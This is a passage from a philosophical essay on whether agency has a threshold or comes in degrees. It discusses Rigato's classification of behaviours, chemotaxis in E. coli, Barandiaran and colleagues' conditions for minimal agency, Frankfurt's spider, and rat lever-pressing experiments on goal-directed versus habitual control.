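|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie-like behaviour | Anarchic hand; absent-minded behaviour | Surroundings or nerve activity | No |
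| Alienated behaviour | Utilization behaviour; hypnosis | Surroundings and an implanted intention | No |
| Reactive behaviour | Tics that come without warning; a nervous gunman's twitch | Surroundings, with nerve activity or emotion | No |
| Purposive behaviour | Tics that follow an urge; kleptomania; addiction; anger | An inner drive | With effort |
| **"The agent enters the picture"** | | | |
| Spontaneous action | Making breakfast as usual | Reasons and standing intentions | Easily |
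| Action on the spot | Picking a pair of socks | A quick decision | Easily |
| Deliberative action | Deciding whether to take a job far away | Weighing reasons, then deciding | Easily |

A patient with an anarchic hand may button his shirt with one hand while the other unbuttons it. Patients with utilization behaviour, which follows damage to the frontal lobes, use whatever they see. If someone shows them two pairs of glasses in turn, they put on the first and then put the second on over it. The nervous gunman wants to shoot someone, but his nerves make his finger twitch on the trigger before he has decided to fire.

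Rigato argues that the threshold for agency lies between purposive behaviour and spontaneous action. Above it, people use their power to form intentions, and they respond to reasons. A man walking to his car need not think about his steps, but if he remembers that he parked in another street, he will change direction. Below the threshold, urges, emotions or outside stimuli produce the movement directly.

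Rigato therefore combines a scale with a threshold. She writes that both actions and the behaviour below the threshold come in degrees, but she calls the gap between passive and active movement the crucial one. Deliberation is at the top of her scale, and the minimum for action is well above the reflexes.

Rigato's minimum for action is higher than Davidson's. A kleptomaniac who steals a scarf knows that she is stealing, watches the shop assistant, picks her moment and does what she most wants to do just then. Davidson would surely say that she takes the scarf intentionally. Rigato denies that the theft is an action, because the woman gives in to an urge instead of forming an intention of her own. She says the same about an addict who takes heroin, even though he can choose how much, and about people who say things in a rage that they had promised themselves not to say. So two philosophers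 who both make intention the threshold can still disagree about a large range of ordinary behaviour.

There is probably no gap where Rigato draws the line. According to her table, people can stop purposive behaviour with effort and spontaneous actions easily, which is a difference of degree. Responding to reasons also comes in degrees. One addict might refuse the drug if a policeman were in the room but not to protect his health, while another might refuse it for either reason. Rigato could reply that the line depends on whether the person forms an intention, and that ease of control is only a sign of this. But then she would need another way to tell that the kleptomaniac has formed no intention.

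How the behaviour feels does not settle this either. Patients with utilization behaviour seem to regard what they do as voluntary, and some people with Tourette's syndrome think of their tics as part of who they are. Rigato may be right to place both behaviours below the threshold anyway, but she does so partly because we would not hold these people responsible for them.

### Keys in the wrong place

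Rigato gives the example of a man who comes home, absent-mindedly puts his keys somewhere odd and then spends twenty minutes looking for them. If someone asks why he put them there, he says he doesn't know. She also mentions people who answer questions while watching television without realising what they are saying. She puts both cases in the lowest category, with the anarchic hand, because the person neither intends the movement nor is aware of it.

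Rigato recognises that this is more controversial than her verdict on the anarchic hand, because absent-minded behaviour fits a person's habits. Someone who distractedly drops her car keys into the side pocket of her bag, for example, would be very unlikely to flush them down the toilet. But Rigato sees no reason to classify the two cases differently, since both lack awareness and intention.

Her own discussion of the anarchic hand suggests a reason. Patients often have little feeling of where the hand is or how it is moving, while absent-minded people have no such loss. Rigato sets this difference aside, arguing that patients disown the hand because they cannot control it, not because they cannot feel it. If control is what matters, absent-minded behaviour should rank much higher. When someone says "Not there!", the man with the keys stops, whereas the patient may have to hold the anarchic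 hand down with the other one. Rigato writes that absent-minded people temporarily lack the ability to change course, but it seems more accurate to say that they have the ability and do not notice a need to use it.

The man's later ignorance is also weak evidence that he was unaware at the time. He may have known that he was putting down his keys and forgotten a minute later. People forget most of what they do in a day, including conversations in which they spoke deliberately.

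Rigato treats distracted driving as an action, because a driver who turns left without paying attention can say afterwards why she did so, and the turn serves her general intention to get home. Many absent-minded acts also serve a general intention. For example, a man clearing the breakfast table might put the cereal in the fridge and the milk in the cupboard. He intends to put things away, and he is doing so, but in the wrong places. By Davidson's criterion this is an ordinary mistake, and so an action, just as misreading a sign is. The man with the keys may also have meant to empty his hands when he came in.

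Absent-minded acts are a weaker objection to Davidson than the idle tongue, because there is usually something the person means to do. They are a better objection to Rigato, who seems to place them too low. She does not discuss the tongue, which would be hard to place in her table. It belongs at the bottom because the woman is not aware of it and does not intend it, but it also belongs with spontaneous actions because she can stop it as easily as any of them. A classification that scored awareness, intention and control separately would avoid this conflict. This supports the idea that agency has several dimensions more than the idea that it has a single scale.

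### Whether intentions come in degrees

An intention threshold is sharp only if there is a definite answer to whether a person has an intention. McGinn is torn about whether intentions have degrees. One argument McGinn gives that they do is that intentions come from beliefs and desires, and may inherit their varying strength. A man might have a faint wish for a beer and believe that there is probably none nearby, but have a passion for pineapple and feel certain that there is one within reach. It seems natural to say that he intends to get the pineapple more strongly than he intends to look for the beer. But an intention that leads to action seems to be all-or-nothing, as McGinn thinks actions are.

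McGinn suggests that the word "intention" may cover two things. One results from a person's beliefs and desires and varies in strength. The other is the immediate trigger of the action, which is either on or off. If Davidson's condition concerns the trigger, the threshold can be sharp. But some event in the brain presumably triggers an idle tongue movement too, so a defender of Davidson would need to explain why that event is not an intention.

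In *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008), Richard Holton calls an intention partial when a person has it alongside at least one alternative intention that serves the same end. Suppose a woman's car won't start on the morning of a job interview. She rings a taxi firm and, while waiting for an answer, messages a neighbour to ask for a lift. She partly intends to go by taxi and partly intends to go with the neighbour, but her ringing the taxi firm is fully intentional. Partial intentions show that people can be only partly committed to a plan, but they do not change Davidson's threshold.

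Degrees of strength could matter more, depending on how much intention an action needs. If any intention at all is enough, the threshold can still be sharp, as it is for "bent". If an action needs more than a minimal intention, there may be no exact point at which the intention is strong enough. There could also be borderline cases at the bottom of the scale. Someone's urge to scratch an itchy nose may grow into an intention over several seconds, and perhaps no fact settles when it became one. In either case the threshold would be vague.

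Even if intentions come in degrees, it would not follow that agency does. A man who walks to the gym half-heartedly, hoping to find it closed, walks there just as much as his more eager friend does. A gradualist who considers him less of an agent would have to argue that agency consists in strength of intention, which would make stubborn people greater agents than easy-going ones. Degrees of intention also can't explain the idle tongue movement, because the woman does not have even a weak intention to move her tongue.

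## Whether a bacterium or a walking spider is an agent

If a woman can move her tongue without intending to and the movement is still her own, then creatures that never form intentions might act too. Pacherie sees a difficulty in starting from intentional agency, and these creatures illustrate it. Saying that a spider acts without intending or deliberating doesn't explain how it differs from a falling stone, which doesn't intend or deliberate either. Several philosophers have therefore started with the simplest creatures that seem to do anything and asked what they have that stones don't.

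### How E. coli climbs a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards certain sugars and amino acids, a behaviour that biologists call chemotaxis. Each cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has several thin filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. The cell cannot steer, but it still makes its way towards food:

1. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight line. This is a run, and it typically lasts about a second.
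2. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. Its next run starts in a new direction, which is largely a matter of chance.
3. Receptors on the cell's surface bind molecules of the attractive chemical. The more they bind, the less the cell produces of a signal that switches the motors to clockwise. A rise in concentration therefore makes tumbles rarer and prolongs the current run.
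4. Over the next few seconds, enzymes alter the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level, even if the concentration stays high. This gives the cell a short memory. It responds to whether there is more of the chemical than there was a few seconds ago.

Runs last longer than usual when they happen to lead up the gradient, but not when they lead down it. Suppose for simplicity that a cell covers 20 thousandths of a millimetre per second and can move only up or down. If its upward runs last 1.5 seconds and its downward runs last 1 second, each pair of runs takes it up 30 thousandths of a millimetre and down 20, for a net gain of 10, or five times its own length. It does this without detecting which way is up. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) points out that the bacterium has no access to its own position or movement. It registers only one quantity, which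 rises and falls.

*E. coli* can also be attracted to chemicals that do it no good. Mutants that cannot digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it, because their receptors respond to the sugar itself and not to any benefit from it. But the cell has other receptors that respond to changes in its energy supply, so its metabolism has some influence on where it goes.

### Three conditions for minimal agency

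Barandiaran and colleagues roughly describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions from this description, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

The first condition is individuality. An agent must set its own boundary, without an observer to decide what belongs to it. A pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. In a living cell, each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. *E. coli* clearly meets this condition, because its metabolism builds the membrane that holds the metabolism together.

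The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. It would be natural to say that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do not help much either. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in almost the same way, and gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the system sometimes changes the terms of the interaction. They write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment and Q for the conditions that govern how the two affect each other:

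dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third breaks this symmetry because, during some interval T, the system's own state changes p, which is one or more of the conditions in Q. The diver changes p when she pushes off from the rock, and after that she can simply fall. For *E. coli*, p could be how often the motors reverse.

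The third condition is normativity, which means that the system must regulate its interaction by a norm of its own that it can fail to meet. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A bacterium can fail to find food, and if it keeps failing, it will die. Barandiaran and colleagues derive the norm from this precariousness. Since the cell lasts only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself, some conditions are good or bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks of them.

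All three conditions are necessary. A Parkinson's tremor originates in the person's own body but does not follow any norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the norm comes from the kitten's need for warmth, but the cat does the regulating.

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that the bacterium is an agent, provided that its chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. They add in a footnote that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, acts on the system like an outside constraint. The mutant's pursuit of galactose seems to fit that description. *E. coli* therefore meets the third condition only because its metabolism also affects its swimming, and this effect could be large or small.

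### Why a thermostat fails

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit that starts the boiler. When the room is warm enough, the strip bends back and the boiler stops. Like the bacterium, the device responds to one changing quantity and tends to keep it within a favourable range.

The thermostat fails the first condition, individuality, because its parts do not produce or maintain one another. If someone removed the strip and left it in a drawer for years, it would decay no faster than it would in place. Whether the boiler belongs to the system also depends on who is describing it, as Barandiaran and colleagues say of the parts of a clock. The second condition is harder to judge. The state of the strip changes how the house exchanges heat with the outside, so the third equation seems to hold, but without individuality it is unclear which system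 is making the change.

The thermostat fails on normativity because a householder chooses the 20 degrees, and if the room freezes, she suffers and the thermostat does not. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, similarly holds that designers set the goals of thermostats and guided missiles, while the goals of organisms are their own. But a designer could narrow the gap by giving the thermostat a battery that fails below 10 degrees. The thermostat would then have a small stake in the temperature, since it would stop working unless it kept the room warm. The designer could next add a mechanism that replaces worn parts, and then one that makes the replacements. Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to be alive, so their definition does not rule out an artificial agent, whether a robot or a language model, that sustains itself in a comparable way.

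### Frankfurt's spider and Burge's whole organism

Harry Frankfurt proposed another low threshold in 1978. When a spider walks across a table, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example, it directly controls its legs, and their movements have a purpose for the spider. Now suppose that a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern. The legs move as before, but the spider is not walking. Frankfurt uses this contrast against the view that intention is what makes a movement an action:

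1. A spider's walking differs from having its legs pulled as an action differs from a mere happening.
2. The contrast between a person's actions and the mere movements of her body is the same contrast.
3. Spiders do not form intentions or deliberate.
4. Therefore intention does not explain the contrast, in spiders or in people.

The second premise is the weakest. If Boyle is right that human and animal agency differ in kind, intention could still explain the human case. The third premise is not certain either, since some jumping spiders take detours during which they lose sight of their prey.

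Frankfurt himself argues that a movement is an action only if the agent guides it. He calls behaviour purposive when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise disturb its course, but purposive behaviour is not always action. A person's pupils widen purposively as the light fades, but a mechanism in her, rather than the person herself, adjusts them. An agent can guide a movement without intervening. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the brake, but he is guiding the car as long as he is ready and able to correct it.

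Guidance fits the idle tongue movement better than intention does, since the woman can stop the movement. The guidance condition is less helpful with bacteria, because applying it requires us to distinguish the agent's adjustments from those of a mechanism inside the agent. In *E. coli*, receptors, enzymes and motors make every adjustment, and it is hard to say what more the bacterium could contribute.

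On Tyler Burge's account of primitive agency, behaviour counts as action if the whole organism coordinates it and it comes from the organism's central capacities for behaviour. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs, can therefore act. The widening of a pupil is not an action, because only part of the organism produces it. The spinal frog's wipe presumably fails to count for the same reason, however well the frog aims. It is less clear whether a sea urchin coordinates its movement as a whole. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll remarked that when a dog runs, the animal moves its legs, but when a sea urchin runs, the legs move the animal.

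It is unclear what "central" means in a single cell. If it meant control by the nucleus, no bacterium could act, since bacteria have no nucleus. But having a nucleus seems to have little to do with whether *E. coli* swims as a unit. One signal inside the cell affects all its motors, which is at least a simple kind of coordination.

The table compares the three thresholds. Frankfurt and Burge did not discuss every case, so some entries apply their conditions for them.

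| Case | Barandiaran and colleagues | Frankfurt | Burge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider walking | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Spider with its legs pulled by strings | No agency | No agency | No agency |
| Parkinson's tremor | No agency | No agency | No agency |
| Pupil widening in the dark | Unclear | No agency | No agency |
| *E. coli* climbing a gradient | Agency, if metabolism affects its swimming | Unclear | Probably agency |
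| Thermostat starting the boiler | No agency | Unclear | No agency |

### A lower threshold is still a threshold

A view that extends agency to bacteria need not be gradualist. It can count more things as agents without making any of them partial agents, just as lowering the voting age from 18 to 16 adds voters who each have a full vote. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent by conditions that a system either meets or fails, and by that definition a bacterium is as much an agent as a person is. Whether agency has degrees on such a view depends on whether a system can meet each condition more or less fully.

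Individuality probably can vary in degree. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a thought experiment in which we move something from its place to a random spot in its normal environment and see whether it maintains itself and reproduces. A bacterium and a hive of bees pass, but a heart fails unless a surgeon connects it to the right vessels. Many cells from a human body would survive for a while elsewhere in the body, and some would divide. Some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, encode the enzymes they need, while the rest depend on enzymes from others. Bourrat and Barron use the test as a cut-off, and only to decide what is a candidate for having goals. But survival seems to be a matter of degree, since things can survive for a while or with help from neighbours.

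Interactional asymmetry varies more clearly. *E. coli* can change little about its movement except how often it tumbles, whereas a spider controls its speed and direction and can stop, jump or spin a thread. But Barandiaran and colleagues require only that a system can make some such changes at some times. The condition therefore works like "wet" or "bent", in that any degree above zero satisfies it.

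They write that the presence of normativity can be "stronger or weaker" and mention degrees of improvement and adequacy. This could mean that a norm is met more or less well, or that it has more or less influence on behaviour. A bacterium that climbs slowly meets its norm less well than one that climbs fast, but being less successful doesn't stop something from being an agent. Variation in the norm's influence is more relevant to agency. The mutant chasing useless galactose is an example, because the cell's needs do less to control its swimming.

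So agency can require all three conditions and still come in degrees above that threshold, as the mixed view holds. Barandiaran and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since they also describe higher forms of agency that deal with more of space and time. A honeybee may find its way home by matching what it sees to a remembered sequence of views, some animals also use distances, and people can think about places and dates in the abstract. They describe this development as partly steady growth and partly a series of qualitative transitions.

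Neither creature ranks above the other on every one of these scales. A spider has far more control over its movements than *E. coli*, but *E. coli* can make all the amino acids it needs from a simple sugar and a few salts, while a spider has to get many of them from its prey. If individuality means producing one's own parts, the bacterium ranks higher on that scale.

Frankfurt's and Burge's conditions can also be met to different degrees. A driver may be able to correct the car in a light wind but not on ice, and a creature's movements can be more or less coordinated. But these differences, like differences in skill, do not by themselves make agency a matter of degree.

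### Whether these accounts count too much as agency

Fulda places bacteria between machines and thinking creatures, as agents that respond to the opportunities their surroundings offer. They adapt too well to be mere machines, Fulda argues, but they do not respond to rational norms in the open-ended way that thinking creatures do. If we required cognition for agency, we would wrongly have to treat them as one or the other. Someone who regards cognition as essential to agency will not accept this middle category, and Steward's threshold is also higher. But calling a bacterium a chemical machine is not enough to show that it isn't an agent, since a person's muscles and nerves work by chemistry too.

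Sweating is a more serious problem for Barandiaran and colleagues' account. A man on a hot day is a self-maintaining individual. His body changes how it exchanges heat with the air in a way that helps keep him alive. He seems to meet all three conditions, but sweating, like blushing, is something that happens to him. The same is true of his pupils widening, if that helps him avoid danger.

The footnote about subsystems might exclude these cases, because sweat glands and pupils follow a local routine. But *E. coli* also swims using a specialised pathway, and the paper counts it as an agent because the cell's metabolism can influence that pathway. The man's general condition influences his sweating too, since he sweats less when dehydrated. So sweating is agency if influence from the whole body is enough, and if it isn't enough, the bacterium's swimming may not be agency either.

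Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that their definition picks out agents, not actions, and that the man is an agent whose body sweats to help keep him one. This is reasonable, but under their definition a system is an agent with respect to a particular interaction with its environment, and exchanging heat through sweat is such an interaction. They probably need to add something like Burge's requirement that the whole organism coordinate the behaviour.

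Another consequence is that agents may contain agents. White blood cells called neutrophils chase bacteria through the body, much as an amoeba chases its prey. Barandiaran and colleagues expect this kind of nesting, and it need not be absurd, since a committee can act and so can each of its members. But anyone who accepts it has to distinguish what a person does from what her cells do, because a person does not catch a bacterium when one of her neutrophils does.

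### Whether biology needs the word

The Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) describes agency as a real and general characteristic of living things, but acknowledges that biologists have no widely accepted theory of it. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue that biologists don't need one. They mainly dispute the claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They reply that in organisms without complex nervous systems, being goal-directed is just being well adapted, which natural selection explains. Since mechanisms explain how the adapted behaviour works, they see nothing left for agency to explain.

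One of DiFrisco and Gawne's examples is *E. coli*, which switches on genes for digesting lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is available. Some biologists call this a decision. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to say that the cell has two stable states and that sugar levels move it from one to the other, because that description leads to models that experimenters can test. They add that if switching between stable states were a sign of agency, agency would extend to convection cells, the regular patterns of flow that form in a heated liquid. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer this last point, because the liquid depends on a container and heater that someone else supplies and that it does not regulate.

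DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone can identify a creature's goals from its behaviour. All animals tend towards death, and heavy objects tend to stay near the ground, but nobody supposes that these are their goals. Fulda answers by asking what would happen in other circumstances. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would have gone left if the gazelle had, and an amoeba similarly adjusts to its prey's movements. Experimenters can check such claims by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes to suit the goal.

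When applied to *E. coli*, this method suggests that some of the bacterium's behaviour has a narrower goal than nourishment. If the goal were nourishment, a mutant that cannot digest galactose should stop swimming towards it. The mutant keeps swimming towards the sugar, so this behaviour seems to aim only at binding the chemical to its receptors. DiFrisco and Gawne would say that natural selection explains the link to nourishment, because ancestors with these receptors usually found food where they found the sugar.

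In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball accepts that mechanisms and natural selection produce agency, but argues that DiFrisco and Gawne have mistaken "agency", the name of a phenomenon, for a rival explanation of it. Biologists can describe photosynthesis one molecule at a time without concluding that it is unreal. Natural selection also does not fully explain any capacity. It produced eyes, but explaining how they work requires optics and neuroscience. Ball hopes that a theory of agency would explain how creatures in general settle conflicts between goals, as when a hungry fox sees a hare but has cubs to guard.

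Ball's reply shows that agency could be real even if mechanisms explain everything an organism does. But Ball does not answer the challenge to name a discovery that biologists made by thinking of organisms as agents, and the theory Ball describes does not yet exist. Classifying bacteria as agents does not depend on such a discovery, however. Whales, for example, would still be mammals even if a zoologist described every one of them in full without using the word "mammal".

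DiFrisco and Gawne make a separate argument against gradualists, who suppose that human agency evolved from something bacteria already had to a lesser degree. They point out that birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, and that saying those dinosaurs could fly a little explains nothing. This is a good argument against assuming that every capacity was present in some degree from the beginning. Ball answers that it works against bacterial agency only if agency requires something bacteria lack, such as conscious deliberation, which is the point in dispute. The example also doesn't show that flight has no degrees, since a chicken can barely clear a fence and a swift can stay in the air for months.

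## Whether a rat pressing a lever acts for reasons

Psychologists teach a hungry rat to press a lever for food, make the food repulsive to it, and then see whether it keeps pressing. The test resembles that of the mutant bacteria, which chase galactose that is useless to them. Some rats slow down and others don't. Whether any of them press for a reason depends partly on what explains this difference.

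### Making the food repulsive

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments of this kind, which had the same stages:

1. Hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever. They also received a second type that arrived whether they pressed or not. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second.
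2. The experimenters then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by making it ill after eating. In the experimental group this was the food the rats had earned, and in the control group it was the free food.
3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Illness alone can't explain this, because the control rats had been ill too, and later tests confirmed that their aversion was about as strong. The rats also received no food during the test, so they couldn't learn from pressing that the lever now brought something nasty. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad.

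The result cannot easily be explained by an older theory of learning, on which a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and the animal needs no memory of the reward itself. If that were so, spoiling the food afterwards should make no difference to how often the rat presses. According to De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, the rat must also know that pressing produces the food, and be able to judge the food by its current needs and use that judgment when it presses or holds back. Psychologists call this goal-directed control, which means choosing behaviour by representing its outcome and that outcome's current value.

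Some behaviour that looks goal-directed may not be. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a food bowl moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so a chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson discussed this result in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990) and concluded that running towards food is poor evidence that an animal knows what running will achieve. They thought the rats' lever pressing was better evidence, because a belief about what pressing does and a desire for the food together explain why the pressing changed.

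### When pressing becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. After he devalued the food, the rats with 100 rewards pressed less, as before. The rats with 500 rewards pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Their pressing was under habitual control, meaning that a learned link between situation and response produced it regardless of the food's current value. Computer scientists have built a similar division between habitual and value-sensitive control into learning programs.

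According to Dickinson (1985), pressing becomes a habit when a well-trained rat no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, so repetition itself may not be the cause. A rat can notice this connection early in training, when its pressing rate varies, but not once it always presses at the same rate. As evidence, Dickinson pointed out that even brief training tends to produce habits if pressing faster brings hardly any extra food.

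Later experiments with rats and mice gave mixed results. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many found no habit even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats pressed a lever for alcohol, and giving them alcohol beforehand made them press less both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats adjusted their pressing to the food's lower value after 16 training sessions, but not after 2 or 8.

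Predictability seems to matter too. Thrailkill and colleagues reported in 2018 that rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewards if pressing the lever was rewarded during only half of the tones they heard. Rats whose presses were rewarded during every tone formed a habit. The experimenters suspect that animals stop attending to what they are doing once they can count on the result.

In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) gave 24 rats two levers, one at a time, for 15 sessions. For half of the rats, a reward became available every 15 seconds on average, and for the rest, every 90 seconds. When the experimenters then devalued the food, the rats on the 15-second schedule kept pressing for it, while those on the 90-second schedule pressed less. But the first group had also earned about 1,400 rewards, and the second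 about 470. In a second experiment that swapped these totals, both groups pressed less after the food was devalued. Neither frequent rewards nor a large number of them was enough alone to create a habit.

The overtraining effect is even harder to find in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 31 people who pressed keys to earn snacks. After one day of training, people who had eaten their fill of a snack pressed less for it, but after three days they kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues then failed to produce the effect in five experiments, two of which used the same task. In one of the others, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students. Those who had practised more were no more likely to press the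 pedal for the disconnected wrist.

Some apparent habits in people may not be habits. Someone who is too full to eat a snack may still press for it because she wants it for later. To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, used monetary rewards and devalued one by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day. Most students stopped pressing for the losing outcome, and those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the change.

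There is therefore good evidence that a rat can press a lever under either kind of control, but much weaker evidence that repetition alone turns one kind into the other. The philosophical puzzle depends only on the first claim.

### The novice and the veteran

Suppose two rats have learned to press a lever for food pellets that they now find disgusting. The rat that has earned 100 pellets slows down, while the rat that has earned 500 keeps pressing for food it would not eat. Their presses look the same, but the first rat's pressing is goal-directed and the second's is habitual.

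Dickinson writes that the same activity can be "either an action or a habit", depending on the training. Here "action" is a technical term for goal-directed behaviour. In the ordinary sense, people also act out of habit. A woman who walks into her bathroom during a power cut may flick the light switch even though she knows that nothing will happen, and flicking it is still something she does. If habits weren't actions in this sense, a rat could stop acting just by practising, which would be strange, since practice usually makes animals better at doing things.

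A rat with long training still has the capacity for goal-directed control. In 2021 Steinfeld and Bouton reported that rats that pressed a lever out of habit in one box became sensitive to the food's value again when they pressed a lever in a different box. In other experiments, an unexpected meal of different pellets just before the test had the same effect. An animal can even be under both kinds of control in the same task. After long training, the mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* no longer adjusted their lever pressing to the food's value, but they did adjust their licking and how often they checked for food. We can therefore learn very little about whether an animal is an agent from the fact that one of its behaviours is habitual.

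Gradualists can still say that the novice's presses show more agency than the veteran's. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, holds that systems become more agentive as they get better at representing goals, working out how to achieve them, and keeping their behaviour consistent in purpose. The veteran does poorly on consistency because it works for pellets it refuses to eat.

A threshold theorist can reply that the veteran's pressing is less sensible but no less an action. When a man buys a second umbrella because he has forgotten that he owns one, his purchase is not very sensible, but it is still fully an action. The man, however, has a reason to buy it, even if a poor one, because he wants to stay dry. It is not clear that the veteran has any reason to press. If agency consists in responding to reasons, the two rats could therefore differ in agency.

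### Reasons with and without reflection

Christine Korsgaard sets a demanding standard for acting on a reason. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and that a desire becomes a reason only if it survives this scrutiny. Rats presumably can't scrutinise their desires, so neither the novice nor the veteran has reasons in her sense.

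This is a threshold for acting on reasons, and it is a threshold for agency only if all action is action for reasons. Korsgaard does not accept this premise, and in *Self-Constitution* (2009) she treats animals as agents whose instincts play the role that principles play for people. Davidson's views exclude rats from agency entirely. He argued in *Rational Animals* that only creatures with language have beliefs. Without beliefs a rat can't do anything intentionally, so by his condition for agency it isn't the agent of anything. This would put the novice's pressing in the same class as falling off a table, although the novice changed what it did when its food went bad.

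In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Boyle criticises the idea that people have the same perceptions and desires as other animals, plus a separate ability to monitor them. If the two were separate, he argues, it would be hard to explain how reason could influence desire, much as Descartes had trouble explaining how an immaterial mind could move a body. Boyle concludes that rationality transforms the capacities to perceive and desire, so that wanting something is different for a person than for a rat.

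Brain findings that seem to favour the additive view may also be compatible with Boyle's. According to de Wit and colleagues, people and rats both have separate circuits for goal-directed and habitual control. In people, stronger connections in the goal-directed circuit go with better adjustment to a devalued outcome, and stronger connections in the habitual circuit go with worse adjustment. Boyle could accept that the circuits are shared and still point to a difference in what people do with them. The woman who flicks the switch during a power cut recognises it as a mistake and can explain it if someone asks. No one has reported a rat that treats its useless presses as mistakes. If Boyle is right, there may be no single scale for comparing the woman with the rat, but rats could still be agents.

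Other philosophers think an animal can have a reason without reflecting on it. In *Can Animals Act for Reasons?* (2009), Hans-Johann Glock holds that reasons are typically facts about the world. When a man takes an umbrella because it is raining, his reason is the rain, and he does not need to think about his own beliefs to act on it. Similarly, an animal can act on a fact it has noticed. The novice rat presses because pressing brings food, and it presses less once the food is no longer worth having, so it seems to meet this condition.

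The veteran is harder to classify on Glock's view. It presses because it is in the box with the lever, a fact it has noticed. But if every fact that sets off a response is a reason, then blinking by reflex counts as acting for a reason. Glock's condition needs a further requirement, perhaps that the fact must bear on something the animal wants. With that requirement, the novice presses for a reason and the veteran doesn't, though both can act for reasons.

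Susan Hurley's *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003) argues that animals can have reasons in some contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality", and lack them in others. For example, chimpanzees in Sarah Boysen's experiments could act on a rule with symbols but not with food in front of them. Each chimpanzee received whichever of two dishes of sweets it did not point to, but the chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount and so kept getting the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that the chimpanzees had learned, they pointed to the smaller number and got more sweets.

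Hurley's account allows for degrees, because an animal can have few or many of these islands, and each can cover a wider or narrower range of situations. It still has a minimum, since an animal with no islands has no reasons. Goal-directed rats do fairly well on this account, because in Steinfeld and Bouton's experiments their pressing carried over to new boxes, while habits depended on the place where the rat had learned them.

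*Intentional agency* (O'Brien 2019) contrasts a cat with a child. The cat, stalking a pigeon, sees a large dog and retreats. The child, reaching for an apple, sees her friend frown and leaves the apple because she thinks that taking it would be wrong. Unlike the cat, the child treats a consideration as a reason and realises that she has several options. O'Brien suggests that recognising reasons as such could mark off one kind of intentional agent within a wider category that includes both the cat and the child.

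To belong to the wider category of intentional agents, a creature must have desires and be able to behave flexibly when something gets in its way. O'Brien imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly to nectar despite any amount of evidence that a barrier is in the way, and doubts that it is an intentional agent. The veteran rat behaves much like this bee when it presses the lever. But O'Brien requires only the capacity for flexible behaviour, since people who act compulsively are still intentional agents. The veteran rat still has that capacity.

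Even the novice rat may fail another of O'Brien's suggested conditions. An intentional agent should have some independence from its biological desires, including some ability to suppress them that its surroundings do not determine. If hunger makes the rat want pellets and illness makes it stop wanting them, it may have no such independence. O'Brien requires only "a certain degree" of independence, so this condition would set a threshold on something that varies continuously, as legal adulthood sets a threshold on age.

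### Whether the rat settles what happens

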